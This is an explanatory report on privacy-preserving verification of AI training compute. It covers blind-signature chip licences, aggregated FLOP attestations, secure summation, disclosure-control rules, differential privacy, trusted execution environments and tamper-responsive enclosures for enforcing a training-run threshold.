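Computer scientists studied this problem decades ago in databases such as censuses, which should publish group statistics without exposing individuals. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton examined how users can infer protected information from a series of permitted questions. Banning questions about small groups doesn't help much. If keyholders could ask for the total usage of any group of at least 1,000 chips, they could ask about all 100,000, then about all except chip 4711, and subtract to get that chip's usage. In *The Tracker*, Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed that combinations of permitted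 questions can almost always expose the small groups that a system refuses to report on.

*Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, points out that refusing dangerous questions can itself leak information. Suppose the keyholders already know that a total lies between 5.6 and 10 × 10^25 FLOP, and the system refuses any answer that would narrow the range to less than 10%. They ask whether the total is under 6. A "yes" would leave a range of 7%, so the system would refuse, while a "no" would leave everything from 6 to 10, so the system would answer. A refusal therefore reveals that the answer is "yes". The system can prevent this leak by ignoring the true figure and refusing whenever either possible answer would reveal too much, but it will then also refuse some questions whose true answers would have been harmless.

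Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, mention adding random noise as another way to protect individuals. Noise suits averages better than thresholds. A small error in a national average rarely matters, but near a threshold it could trigger an unnecessary vote on a training run or let a run proceed without a required one.

Even a fixed threshold can leak information over time. If a run is "under" at the end of March and "over" at the end of April, it crossed the threshold in April. A rival who knows that the cluster takes 29 days to reach the threshold can infer that the run started between 2 March and 1 April. The monthly answers reveal this even for an approved run, because the keyholders' votes show only that it may proceed.

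The keyholders could largely solve this problem by asking each month whether any run has passed the threshold *without approval*. A developer that obeys the rules answers "no" every month, so a rival learns only that the developer is still obeying them.

### What a request gives away

A developer's request for approval discloses that the company plans a large run and roughly when it hopes to start. Redesigning the monthly report can't hide this from the people who have to vote on the request.

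Licences for individual chips reveal more, because each licence in Petrie's scheme names its chip. With the example regime's six-day licences, 100,000 busy chips use up about 17,300 licences a day, and a keyholder who sees only the rate of requests can multiply it by the life of a licence to work out the number of chips. Chips that start a run together also use up their licences together, which would produce a wave of renewals every six days from the start of the run until its end.

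Licence renewals can even reveal breakdowns. In Petrie's basic design, a chip loses the rest of its current licence when its owner switches it off, so a power cut or repairs would cause early renewals. For chips without secure memory, Petrie suggests that each chip ask the regulator for new authorisation every time it starts up. This stops owners from reusing old licences, but it also notifies the regulator of every restart.

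### Fixed dates, fixed questions and standard licences

Developers would reveal less through timing if they all submitted reports and requests on the same dates, say at the start of each quarter. A request filed on 1 April would then show only that the developer expects to need permission some time before July. However, a developer that becomes ready on 2 April would have to wait until July to file. A developer could hide its intentions better by filing every quarter whether or not it had a run planned, but the keyholders would then have to review runs that nobody meant to carry out.

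Quarterly reports also arrive too late to stop a large training run, since the example cluster could pass the threshold three times over in the 91 days between two reports. Fixed dates are therefore safe only if the chips themselves enforce the limit between reports. O'Gara and colleagues suggest chips that block any work that breaks rules agreed by several governing parties, partly because such chips would have less need to send data to anyone.

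Limiting the questions keyholders can ask has smaller drawbacks. The agreement can fix the wording, the threshold and the dates, and can require the developer's consent to any further question. However, keyholders then can't follow up a suspicion without that consent. They would also need to lower the threshold from time to time, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less compute. Each new threshold should apply only to runs that start after the change, because applying it to past runs would amount to asking another question about the same total.

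With standard licence sizes, a developer can't tailor its requests to its plans. If every licence is for 10^15 cycles, no single licence shows the length of a run, although the number of licences still does. Larger licences need fewer renewals and so reveal less, but they weaken the keyholders' control. If the keyholders refuse to renew, a chip on a six-day licence stops within six days, unless its owner has saved up licences, while a chip on a 90-day licence could run for up to three months.

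The hardware may force the parties towards larger licences anyway. Petrie proposes a type of permanent memory to record which licences a chip has used, but it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits could run on six-day licences for about 19 months, which is short for an expensive chip.

The keyholders could also hide the number of licences by giving every developer the same quota each quarter, regardless of need. But serving customers uses clock cycles just as training does. The example cluster needs about 1.6 million licences a quarter to stay busy, and a run reaches the threshold with half a million, so a quota large enough for ordinary business would also be enough for three runs that should have gone to a vote.

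O'Gara and colleagues also describe hardware that limits how many chips can work together over fast connections, which could separate the two uses. Suppose a routine licence worked only in groups of up to 1,000 chips. At the speeds of the example regime, a group of that size would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but it would probably be big enough to serve most models to customers. Developers could then have a generous supply of routine licences with little risk, and only licences for larger groups would require a vote. The scheme would weaken if developers learned to train one model across many separate groups, and O'Gara and colleagues note that developers are already interested in combining smaller clusters at different sites.

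### Signing without reading

Even with standard sizes and fixed quotas, licences still contain chip identities. A *blind signature*, which lets a signer approve a message without reading it, can hide those too. Chaum proposed the technique in *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983) so that a bank could issue electronic money but could not trace how customers spent it. Applying it to chip licences is an extrapolation from payments, and no AI chip is known to use it.

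*Security Without Identification* (Chaum, 1985) explains blind signatures with an envelope lined with carbon paper. A customer seals a slip of paper in the envelope and takes it to the bank. The bank deducts a dollar from the customer's account and signs the outside, and the carbon copies the signature onto the slip. The customer later removes the slip and spends it. When the slip comes back, the bank recognises its signature but can't tell which of the many envelopes the slip came from. In a licensing scheme, the developer would write a chip's identity and a serial number on the slip, a keyholder would sign the envelope, and the chip would check the signature on the slip.

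The real procedure uses arithmetic instead of paper, and small numbers can illustrate it. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The signer's public key is 3 and its private key is 7, chosen so that raising a number to the 7th power and then raising the result to the 3rd gives back the original number.

1. The developer's message is 5. It picks a secret random number, 2, and raises it to the public power: 2³ = 8.
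2. It multiplies the message by the result: 8 × 5 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. It sends 7 to the signer.
3. The signer raises 7 to its private power, which leaves a remainder of 28, and returns 28.
4. The developer divides by its secret number: 28 ÷ 2 = 14. This is the signature on 5.
5. Anyone can check it with the public key: 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5.

The signer saw only the number 7. A message of 13 with a secret number of 4 would also have produced a 7, so even with unlimited computing power the signer couldn't work out from the 7 which message it had approved. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone could work out the private key from a number as small as 33. *RSA Blind Signatures*, an internet specification published by the RFC Editor, sets out a full version of the method.

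A signer can count the messages it signs even if it can't read them. Decentralized Thoughts' *Blind and Threshold Blind Signatures* (2026) explains that in a sound scheme, each signing session gives the requester at most one usable signature. A keyholder that has signed 500,000 times therefore knows the developer has no more than 500,000 licences.

Some blind signature schemes lose this guarantee when many signing sessions are open at once. Fuchsbauer and Wolf (2023), in *(Concurrently Secure) Blind Schnorr Signatures*, describe an attack on the original blind version of Schnorr signatures, another common type, in which an attacker who opens 256 sessions at the same time could obtain 257 valid signatures. A keyholder that issued thousands of licences a day would almost certainly have many sessions open at once, so it would have to use a scheme designed to withstand this attack.

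Blind signing also works when several keyholders have to approve. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2023) announced a scheme in which no coalition of signers learns anything about the message. *Round-Optimal Threshold Blind Signatures without Random Oracles* (Fuchsbauer, Regen and Wee, 2026) gives a more recent construction that stays secure as long as fewer signers are corrupt than are needed to sign, so it could tolerate two under the example regime's three-of-five rule. Fedimint's *Threshold Blind Signatures* describes a method of this kind in electronic cash software, where a group of "guardians" jointly signs notes without any guardian learning which note it signed.

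If a keyholder signs messages without reading them, the developer could write a licence for a thousand times the normal allowance. Chaum's solution was to use a different signature for each denomination. If chips accept a particular key only for licences of 10^15 cycles, it doesn't matter what allowance the developer writes in the message.

Fuchsbauer and Wolf discuss two more flexible solutions. A *partially blind* signature leaves an agreed part of the message visible, which here could be the allowance, while the chip's identity stays hidden. Their own *predicate blind* signature hides the whole message but requires the requester to prove that it meets a condition. In their example, a payment provider can confirm that a transfer is within a legal limit without learning the amount. On an ordinary laptop, producing the proof took under one or two seconds with signatures designed for the purpose,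 depending on the proof system, and around one or three minutes with the type that Bitcoin uses. Half a million licences would take a single laptop about six days at one second each, or almost a year at one minute each, so the chip maker's choice of signature would considerably affect the computing time.

### Where blind signing fits

Blind signing hides the contents of a licence request from the keyholder, but the keyholder still sees who submitted it and when. Chaum noticed the same weakness in payments. If money left one account just as it arrived in another, the bank could match the two changes, so customers have to hold notes for a while before spending them. A developer could likewise collect licences well before a run, but keyholders want to prevent such stockpiling. An expiry date in the visible part of each licence would limit the stockpile, provided the chip had a clock that its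 owner couldn't set back.

These limits are tolerable for routine allowances, because the keyholder only has to decide whether the developer has reached its quota, and it can count signatures without reading them. But it can no longer single out chips. Petrie's regulator could respond to a failed inspection by refusing licences for the missing chips, whereas a keyholder that can't see chip identities could only cut the whole quota, which would also restrict the chips still in place.

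Keyholders have to judge the purpose and safeguards of a large run before approving it, so they need to read the proposal. After approving the run up to a stated size, they could still sign the developer's licences with blind signatures that leave the approved project and the allowance visible but hide the chip identities.

Fair blind signatures offer a compromise on tracing. In *Fair Blind Signatures without Random Oracles*, Fuchsbauer and Vergnaud describe a scheme in which a designated authority can later match a signature to the session that produced it and identify who requested it. If inspectors found a smuggled chip running on a valid licence, the authority could identify the developer that had obtained the licence. But it could also trace every other licence, so giving that power to a rival developer or a foreign government would bring back the original confidentiality problem.

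## Adding up usage so that no single figure is shown

Blind signatures can hide which chips a developer licenses. A later report on those chips' usage can also hide which chips they were, provided it contains only a total. An *aggregated attestation* is a signed statement from one or more meters that gives the sum of their readings but not the individual readings. An example is "the chips that trained this model did 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP". The keyholders can check the signature without seeing any single chip's count.

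### What each kind of sum hides

In the example regime, a run that takes 29 days to reach the threshold produces 2.9 million daily counts, one per chip per day. What a rival can learn depends on which of these counts the meter adds together.

For a training run that uses 100,000 chips over 29 days, adding up usage across chips gives 29 daily totals. These hide what each chip did but show when the run started and whether anything interrupted it. Adding up each chip's usage over the whole run gives 100,000 totals of about 10^21 FLOP each, which hide when the run took place but show how many chips it used. Adding across both chips and time gives a single figure, 10^26 FLOP, which still indicates what the run cost.

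Adding up usage across runs also hides how many projects the developer has and how large each one is. But it can hide whether any run passed the 10^26 FLOP threshold for approval, which the keyholders need to know. For example, a busy cluster might do about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a quarter. That total could come from thirty-one runs of 10^25 FLOP, none of which would need approval, or from three runs of just over 10^26 FLOP, all of which would. The keyholders can use the total to rule out a run that needed approval only when the total itself is under 10^26 FLOP.

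Adding up usage across developers can hide how much compute each company uses, if enough companies contribute. But the total can't show whether any particular company followed the rules.

### Counting one run across many chips

A developer may have reasons to misstate which work belonged to a run. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe two ways it could do this. It could claim that 80% of its cluster was serving customers and 20% was training, when the whole cluster was training one model. It could also report successive stages of one long run as several unrelated runs.

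The flexHEG design, which is tamper-proof and has rules that a quorum of keyholders could update, attaches the compute count to the data. Each AI chip has a *guarantee processor* that monitors its work. In the version relevant here, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor. The overview *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the count as a "receipt" that accompanies each intermediate result and records how much computing went into it. Tracing the receipts back to the model's random starting values gives the total, which therefore includes any work that could have influenced the finished model, however the developer labels it.

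Petrie and Aarne sketch the procedure in four steps:

1. Each chip switches off for long enough to lose any data in its memory, then starts again.
2. Its guarantee processor creates a new identifier for the session and sets the session's FLOP count to zero.
3. The count rises as the chip works. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the processor puts its entire log in front of the data. The log lists every session that has contributed so far, with a FLOP count for each.
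4. The receiving processor compares this log with its own. It adds any sessions that are new to it, and where both logs list the same session, it keeps the higher count.

Keeping the higher count is safe because a session's count never goes down, so the higher figure already includes the lower one.

Each chip lists every session instead of keeping one running total, because running totals would count the same work more than once. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A does 2,000 FLOP of work and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. The correct total is 3,000. With running totals, B would add A's 2,000 to its own 1,000 and report 3,000. A would then add this 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. If the chips exchanged data once more without doing any further work, A's total would rise to 13,000. Chips in a training run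 exchange results constantly, so the error would soon be far larger than the true total.

Keeping the larger of two running totals, instead of adding them, would produce the opposite error, an undercount. If A and B had done 2,000 and 1,000 FLOP separately and then combined their results, the larger total would be 2,000 and B's work would not be counted. Separate entries avoid both errors. When A gets back a log with 2,000 FLOP for A and 1,000 for B, it already has the entry for A, so it adds only the one for B and gets 3,000.

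This detail takes up little space. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the identifier and 12 for the count, so a log of a million sources comes to roughly 30 MB, and one for the example cluster to about 3 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider 30 MB insignificant next to the gigabytes that chips typically exchange, though it would matter more for chips that send many short messages. By contrast, they estimate that a full description of every operation would grow by 1 GB every second on a cluster of 100,000 chips.

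### Work the count could miss

A developer could try to hide earlier FLOP by saving a half-trained model outside the cluster and bringing it back as "training data" with no log attached, so that the guarantee processor would count from zero again. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor record the hash of any data from outside the cluster. An auditor who had inspected the same data could then confirm that people wrote it and that it did not come from earlier computing.

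The system could instead delay outside data, accepting it only if an auditor or a public blockchain had recorded its hash some months earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that if the hardware halts every run at 10^26 FLOP and the delay is three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by restarting from saved copies. Without the delay, the example cluster would get there in under ten months. Customers' messages can't wait three months, so the system would also have to let in small amounts of unexplained data and record how much had entered.

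The count may also miss failed work. If a chip generates an attempt at a problem and never sends it anywhere, the FLOP used to generate it may not appear in any other chip's log. Petrie and Aarne mention failed attempts at generating reasoning examples as a possible case. The count for a model trained by reinforcement learning could therefore be well below the compute its developer used.

The procedure also does not check each chip's own count, so an error in a count would carry through to the total. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor could get the count from performance counters, the code the chip runs or an estimate based on power use.

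### What has to leave the cluster

The guarantee processors need an entry for every source, but the keyholders don't need to see those entries. The log can stay inside the hardware that protects the count, and one processor can add up the entries at the end and sign the total. It could instead compare the total with the threshold and sign only a statement that the total is under it.

Petrie and Aarne's own design reveals more. Data that leaves the cluster can carry a signed certificate containing the detailed log, so that anyone who later combines two pieces of work can see which sources they share and avoid counting them twice. For the example run, this certificate would list about 100,000 sources with about 10^21 FLOP each. The identifiers change with every session and don't name the chips, but a rival could still count them to learn roughly how many chips the run used. Entries with much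 less FLOP than the others would show roughly how many chips had failed or joined late.

Petrie and Aarne note that the detailed log can be combined into a single value as needed. To keep the log confidential, this would have to happen before any data reached a keyholder. The full certificate could still accompany a saved copy of the model, encrypted so that only other guarantee processors could read it, since the design already calls for confidential communication between them. Heim and colleagues describe a similar approach for cloud companies, where data-centre hardware could verify some property of a customer's work and share only the result.

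### Adding across developers with random masks

Some questions concern the whole industry. For instance, before changing the threshold, the keyholders might want to know how much computing all developers combined have used for training. If the developers don't trust anyone to collect their figures, they can calculate the total themselves using a method called *secure summation*.

Suppose developers A, B and C used 7, 4 and 12 units of compute in a quarter, where one unit is 10^25 FLOP. Each pair privately agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, called a *mask*. One member of the pair adds the mask to its figure and the other subtracts it. All three keep only the remainder after dividing by 100, so 123 becomes 23 and −95 becomes 5. Say the masks are 58 for A and B, 31 for A and C, and 76 for B and C.

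| Developer | Calculation | Published number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 + 58 + 31 | 96 |
| B | 4 − 58 + 76 | 22 |
| C | 12 − 31 − 76 = −95 | 5 |

The published numbers add up to 123, which is 23 modulo 100, the correct total. The masks cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. No one can infer anything about A's usage from the 96 alone, because for any figure A might have had, some equally likely pair of masks would have produced 96.

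If C drops out after the others have published, its masks don't cancel. The remaining numbers add up to 118, which leaves a remainder of 18 after the division, but A and B together used 11. A and B would have to start again with a new mask. If they had already completed a total with C and then published one without it, anyone could subtract 11 from 23 and find that C had used 12.

As with any secure computation, a false entry produces a false total. One way to tie each entry to a signed meter reading is to use cryptographic commitments, which can be added together without being opened.

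### Too few developers to hide among

The masks hide everything except the total, but with so few developers the total reveals a lot. If only A and B took part, each could subtract its own usage from the total and learn the other's exactly. With three developers, B and C could pool their figures and subtract them from the total to find A's usage (23 − 4 − 12 = 7).

Statistics offices have the same problem when they publish business figures. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) points out in its chapter *Magnitude tabular data* that collusion need not involve a conspiracy. A financial adviser who works for three of the four companies in a region can calculate the fourth company's turnover from the published total. A cloud company that rented chips to several AI developers would be in a similar position, as would anyone who could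 estimate most of the figures from public data.

A published total can reveal that another contributor exists, which may itself be a secret. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, written by Linehan and Dineen for Ireland's statistics office, gives the hypothetical example of two uranium miners that don't know about each other. If the office published national uranium revenue of €100 million, the miner that had earned €5 million would discover a competitor nineteen times its size. An undeclared government AI project could be exposed the same way if its usage were included in an industry total.

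Statisticians use several rules to decide whether a total is safe to publish:

- The *minimum frequency rule* requires a certain number of contributors, usually three. Linehan and Dineen say that people often cite five for business statistics.
- A *dominance rule* withholds the total if the largest contributors make up more than a set share of it. With one company at 99% and fifty tiny ones making up the rest, the total is almost the same as the big company's figure.
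- The *p% rule* withholds the total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest one's figure too closely. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the total is unsafe when X − x₁ − x₂ is less than p% of x₁.

The handbook recommends the p% rule because a limit on the largest share alone is inadequate. For example, suppose two companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. Both shares are well below a 90% limit, but the smaller company can subtract its own figure from the total and conclude that the other's is at most 51,000, only 2% above the true figure. The handbook also says that the value of p must be kept secret, which would be awkward if the keyholders, including rivals, had negotiated the rule.

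Subtraction can also reveal a withheld figure. In another of the handbook's examples, an industry has a published total of 56,600 and three branches, one of them secret. If the other two are 47,600 and 8,002, the secret one must be 998, so the office also has to withhold a second branch. Keyholders who published a worldwide total and a total for each country would have the same problem with any country that has only one large developer.

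### A rule from competition law

American competition authorities had a similar rule, because companies that know each other's prices can raise them together. *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, 1996) set out a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages among competing health care providers. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data was more than three months old, and each statistic had at least five contributors, none of whom supplied more than 25% of it. The results also had to be combined so that recipients could not identify any one provider's figures. The agencies described these conditions as a "careful balancing" of the data's usefulness against the risk of collusion.

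Limiting each contributor to 25% of the total gives strong protection against a single rival. When the second-largest contributor subtracts its own figure, at least three quarters of the total remains, so its estimate of the largest contribution is at least three times the true figure. If three of five contributors pooled their figures, they could estimate the largest contribution much more accurately, especially if the fifth contributor's share was tiny.

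The rule no longer applies. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, calling them "outdated", according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Withdraws Policy Statements That Defined Limited Safe Harbor for Information Sharing*. Companies well outside health care had relied on them. The Federal Trade Commission also withdrew them, according to American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*. In February 2026, the two agencies began an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). That work was still in progress in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), ITIF asked the agencies to restore the 1996 safety zone as a starting point.

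In May 2026, the Justice Department proposed a more recent set of limits to settle its case against Agri Stats, an American company that collects data from competing meat processors and sells reports back to them. The department had accused Agri Stats of helping processors raise prices. Under the terms in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), totals and averages in the company's main reports would need data from at least three processors, none supplying more than 70%. The data would have to be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days for production decisions. Agri Stats would not be allowed to name or rank the contributors.

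These limits allow much closer estimates than the 1996 rule. If three processors contributed 70%, 29% and 1%, the second could work out that the first contributed at most 71%.

To compare the rules, suppose five developers used 30, 27, 2, 1 and 1 units for training in a quarter, for a total of 61. The second-largest developer can subtract its own 27 from the total and conclude that the leader used at most 34, which is 13% above the true figure of 30.

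| Rule | Contributors needed | Limit on large contributors | Minimum age of data | Allows the total of 61? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum frequency rule | 3 | None | None | Yes |
| p% rule with p = 20 | None | The others must add up to at least 20% of the largest | None | No |
| 1996 safety zone | 5 | 25% each | More than 3 months | No |
| Proposed Agri Stats limits | 3 | 70% each | 45 days on average | Yes, if old enough |

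Five contributors are therefore not enough if two of them do most of the training. The stricter rules would often prevent publication, because only a handful of companies train the largest models.

### Hiding a developer with noise

When a total has too few contributors to hide each one's figure, adding random noise can protect them. The standard way to decide how much noise to add is *differential privacy*, which guarantees that the published result would have been almost equally likely whatever any one contributor had reported. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee: changing one contributor's figure can make any given result at most e^ε times as likely. At ε = 1 that factor is about 2.7, so a rival who sees the result can shift its odds between any two guesses about a developer's usage by at most that factor.

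The most common method draws the noise from a *Laplace distribution*, which is symmetrical around zero and makes large errors rarer than small ones. The average size of the error, ignoring its sign, is

the most that one contributor could change the total ÷ ε.

If a developer might have used anything from zero to 10^26 FLOP, hiding its usage at ε = 1 requires an average error of 10^26 ÷ 1 = 10^26 FLOP, which is as large as the threshold.

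If the meter adds this noise to the example run of 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the result will be above the threshold about 38% of the time, although the run is well below it. A developer that did no training would appear to be over the threshold 18% of the time. An "over" result would therefore hardly help the keyholders tell an idle developer from a busy one. Better engineering can't remove this problem, because the guarantee requires the two to be hard to tell apart.

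A higher ε means less noise and less protection. At ε = 10, the example run would wrongly appear to be over the threshold about 3% of the time, but the report could shift a rival's odds by a factor of up to 22,000. Repeated reports also weaken the guarantee, because their ε values add up. Twelve monthly reports at ε = 1 amount to ε = 12 over the year, and a rival who averaged them could cancel out much of the noise.

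Differential privacy works better for large groups, but there are fewer than a hundred frontier developers. If there were a hundred, each using up to 10^26 FLOP and together using 5 × 10^27, the same noise would cause an average error of only 2%. Noise of 10^21 FLOP, which is one chip's contribution, could hide any single chip in the example run and would change the total by only about 0.001%, but a rival has no interest in a single chip.

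### Deciding on a run or describing an industry

To decide whether a run needs approval, the keyholders need its total usage across all its chips and days, excluding anyone else's usage. The flexHEG count could provide this total. A total for all of a developer's runs would be enough only for a small company.

A larger total can still help if the developer can show where most of it went. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. A data centre's operator adds up its declared and verified work, compares the sum with what its chips could have done, and shows that too little is left over for a forbidden run. If the example developer could prove that 2.5 × 10^26 of its quarterly 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP had served customers, the remaining 6 × 10^25 would be too little for a run above the threshold. A cautious keyholder would start from the 7.9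 × 10^26 FLOP the cluster could have done at the chips' peak speed. The developer would then have to account for the idle time too.

Compute accounting also requires everyone to count the same thing. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they might perform 1.5 times as many FLOP as the developer declares. A run of 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP by the developer's formula would then register on the meter as 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The agreement has to specify which figure counts.

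Totals across developers can show how fast training is growing, which would help the keyholders decide when to change the threshold. They could also show that developers had reported far less computing than the chips on the market could do, though not who was responsible for the difference. The keyholders can't use totals to decide whether any one run may go ahead.

Publishing even these totals could affect how rivals behave. According to the complaint against Agri Stats, its reports included the industry-wide number of newly placed breeder chicks, which indicates about six months ahead how much chicken will reach the market. In 2009 the head of the processor Sanderson Farms told investors "It makes no sense for us to ramp up", because the data showed that nobody else was planning to. In AI, a sharp rise in the industry's total might instead persuade all developers to buy more chips, even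 though it would not show them which competitor had expanded.

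## Checking the record inside sealed hardware

Someone or something has to process the usage record to find out whether a run has passed the threshold. Sealed hardware is an attempt to build a machine that can act as the trusted third party in secure computation. The machine reads the record, runs a check that the developer and the keyholders have agreed on, and releases only the answer, such as "under the threshold".

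The developer needs to know that only the answer leaves the machine, and the keyholders need to know that the machine ran the agreed check on the genuine record. Satisfying both with one machine is hard because whoever makes or houses it may be able to cheat the other side. Engineers have proposed running the check in a protected area of an ordinary processor, in a small guard chip attached to each AI chip, or in a guarded room inside the data centre.

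### Trusted execution environments

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an isolated area of a chip that hides its contents from the machine's operator and can attest to the code it runs. Cloud customers use TEEs to process private data on computers that belong to someone else. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the hardware features behind them:

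1. *Isolation.* The processor encrypts data before sending it to the separate memory chips, and keeps the key where no software can read it. The software that manages the machine handles only scrambled data, although it can still see which parts of the memory a program uses.
2. *Measurement.* As the machine starts up, it hashes each piece of software and combines the hash with the earlier ones in a protected register. If the register holds r and the next piece of software is s, the new value is H(r, H(s)), where H is the hash function. Changing, adding or leaving out any piece changes the final value.
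3. *Remote attestation.* The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and certifies the keys that the chip uses for signing. When someone asks what the chip is running, it signs the final measurement together with a fresh random number from the person asking, so the operator can't reuse an old reply.

In the example regime, the five keyholders would read the source code of the checking program, compile it themselves and note the measurement it should produce. The developer would run the program in a TEE on a record signed by the meters. Each keyholder would send a random number, compare the signed measurement with the expected one and accept the program's answer if the two measurements matched.

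This reverses the usual purpose of a TEE. The developer owns both the machine and the data, so it doesn't need the TEE to keep its record secret. The keyholders rely on the TEE only to show that the developer hasn't swapped the program for one that always outputs "under". If the machine were in a keyholder's building instead, the TEE would also have to keep the record secret from the keyholder. The developer could then send the record in encrypted form and withhold the key until the machine had attested to its software. Nvidia's system for protecting AI models on other companies' servers already works this way.

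The measurement has to cover everything that affects the answer. Gloria Z cites a Trail of Bits security audit of WhatsApp's private AI service, which stressed that settings left out of the measurement were a source of vulnerabilities. If a threshold checker read its limit from an unmeasured settings file, the developer could raise the limit from 10^26 to 10^27 without changing the attestation.

### What AI chips support in 2026

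An ordinary server processor could add up a usage record, so the checking program doesn't need AI chips. TEEs on the AI chips would support the stronger claim that the training software and its metering code ran as the developer declared.

A single Nvidia H100 could already run in this mode. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the Blackwell generation extends the protection to groups of up to eight GPUs with encrypted links between them. Nvidia describes its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat calls it the first to protect a whole rack this way, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle among its first adopters. The example cluster would fill about 1,400 such racks, so the developer would still need a way to combine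 their attestations.

Estimates of how much the protection slows computation vary. Nvidia ran a language model of 397 billion parameters on the same Blackwell system with the protection on and off. Throughput was between 1% and 7.5% lower with it on, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the texts. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found losses of 13% to 27% when serving language models on Blackwell systems. The GPUs did arithmetic at almost full speed, and most of the delay came from moving data between the protected part of the server and the GPU. Both sets of figures are for inference, so they give only a rough idea of the slowdown in training.

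A more serious problem for keyholders is that an attestation covers only one protected environment. Gloria Z points out that the operator could start a second, unmonitored one on the same hardware, and the first would contain no trace of it. Whether this matters depends on how much computing the developer can hide. In the example regime, a hidden 8% of the cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in just under a year. The keyholders would therefore need compute accounting as well.

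They also have to trust the manufacturer. Anyone with its certifying keys can produce a valid attestation for any program, even without the chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so if the developer were American too, the foreign government among the keyholders would be relying on firms subject to the developer's government.

Only the attestation and the answer have to leave the machine. However, each attestation is backed by a certificate that belongs to one chip, and it includes details of that chip's hardware and firmware. A rival that received attestations from the whole cluster could count the machines and see what kind they were. To hide the cluster's size, one machine could check all the others' attestations and issue a single signed answer, but a developer that stole that machine's key could then forge the answer for every chip.

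### A guard chip in a sealed box

In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor that keeps the FLOP count also checks the record. In the version that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, everything that enters the AI chip passes through this processor. The keyholders therefore need to trust the AI chip itself much less, which matters because it is far too complicated for outsiders to examine fully.

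The guarantee processor can be much simpler. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it should be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip as a spot check, which is about 0.5% of the chip's capacity. A small processor is easier to audit, and its makers could publish the design without revealing how the AI chip works. The processor would also need to encrypt data travelling between chips so that nobody could read or alter it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything on an H100's fast links would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's.

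The AI chip and its guarantee processor sit inside a sealed enclosure because the owner could otherwise rewire them. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows damage that an inspector can find later. This is enough if the keyholders only want truthful reports of past use, because a developer that wants to appear honest can't risk being found with broken seals. It won't stop a developer that has decided to leave the agreement openly, so preventing that requires a *tamper-responsive* enclosure, which disables the chip when someone breaks in.

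A mesh of fine conductors embedded in the wall can detect a break-in, because drilling through the wall cuts some of the conductors and changes the mesh's electrical resistance. A battery keeps the sensors working if the owner turns off the power. If the sensors detect a break-in, the enclosure could destroy the chip by discharging capacitors into it or by igniting a small amount of nanothermite, which produces intense heat. A less destructive option is to derive the guarantee processor's secret key from the electrical properties of the wall. A hole would change those properties and make the key unrecoverable, so the processor could no longer sign anything. However, reconstructing the key may take seconds, and some attacks are faster.

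Enclosures of this kind already protect small cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne found four products, from IBM and Private Machines, that held the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that cools it has to pass through or along the wall. Putting a whole rack in one box would simplify the design, but a chip that failed inside would be hard to replace without breaking the seal.

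Petrie and Aarne think that nation states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. That cost matters because a developer hiding a large run might have to open tens of thousands of enclosures without leaving a trace.

### How long flexHEG would take

In Petrie and Aarne's timetable for building the guarantee processor into new AI chips, changing all the leading chip designs might take one to four years, though this is a rough guess. After a new generation goes on sale, the old one remains useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to an Epoch AI analysis of how quickly Nvidia's generations replace each other. This period would be longer if sales of new chips slowed. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work.

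If manufacturers had started in December 2026, the older chips would no longer be used for frontier training by some point between 2030 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build by 2030. Their quicker option is to replace the network card, which connects AI chips to the wider cluster. Amazon already installs network cards of its own design and uses them as a security boundary. A replacement card could go into existing machines, but it would be easier to detach than a circuit inside the chip and would not carry the traffic on the fast links within a rack.

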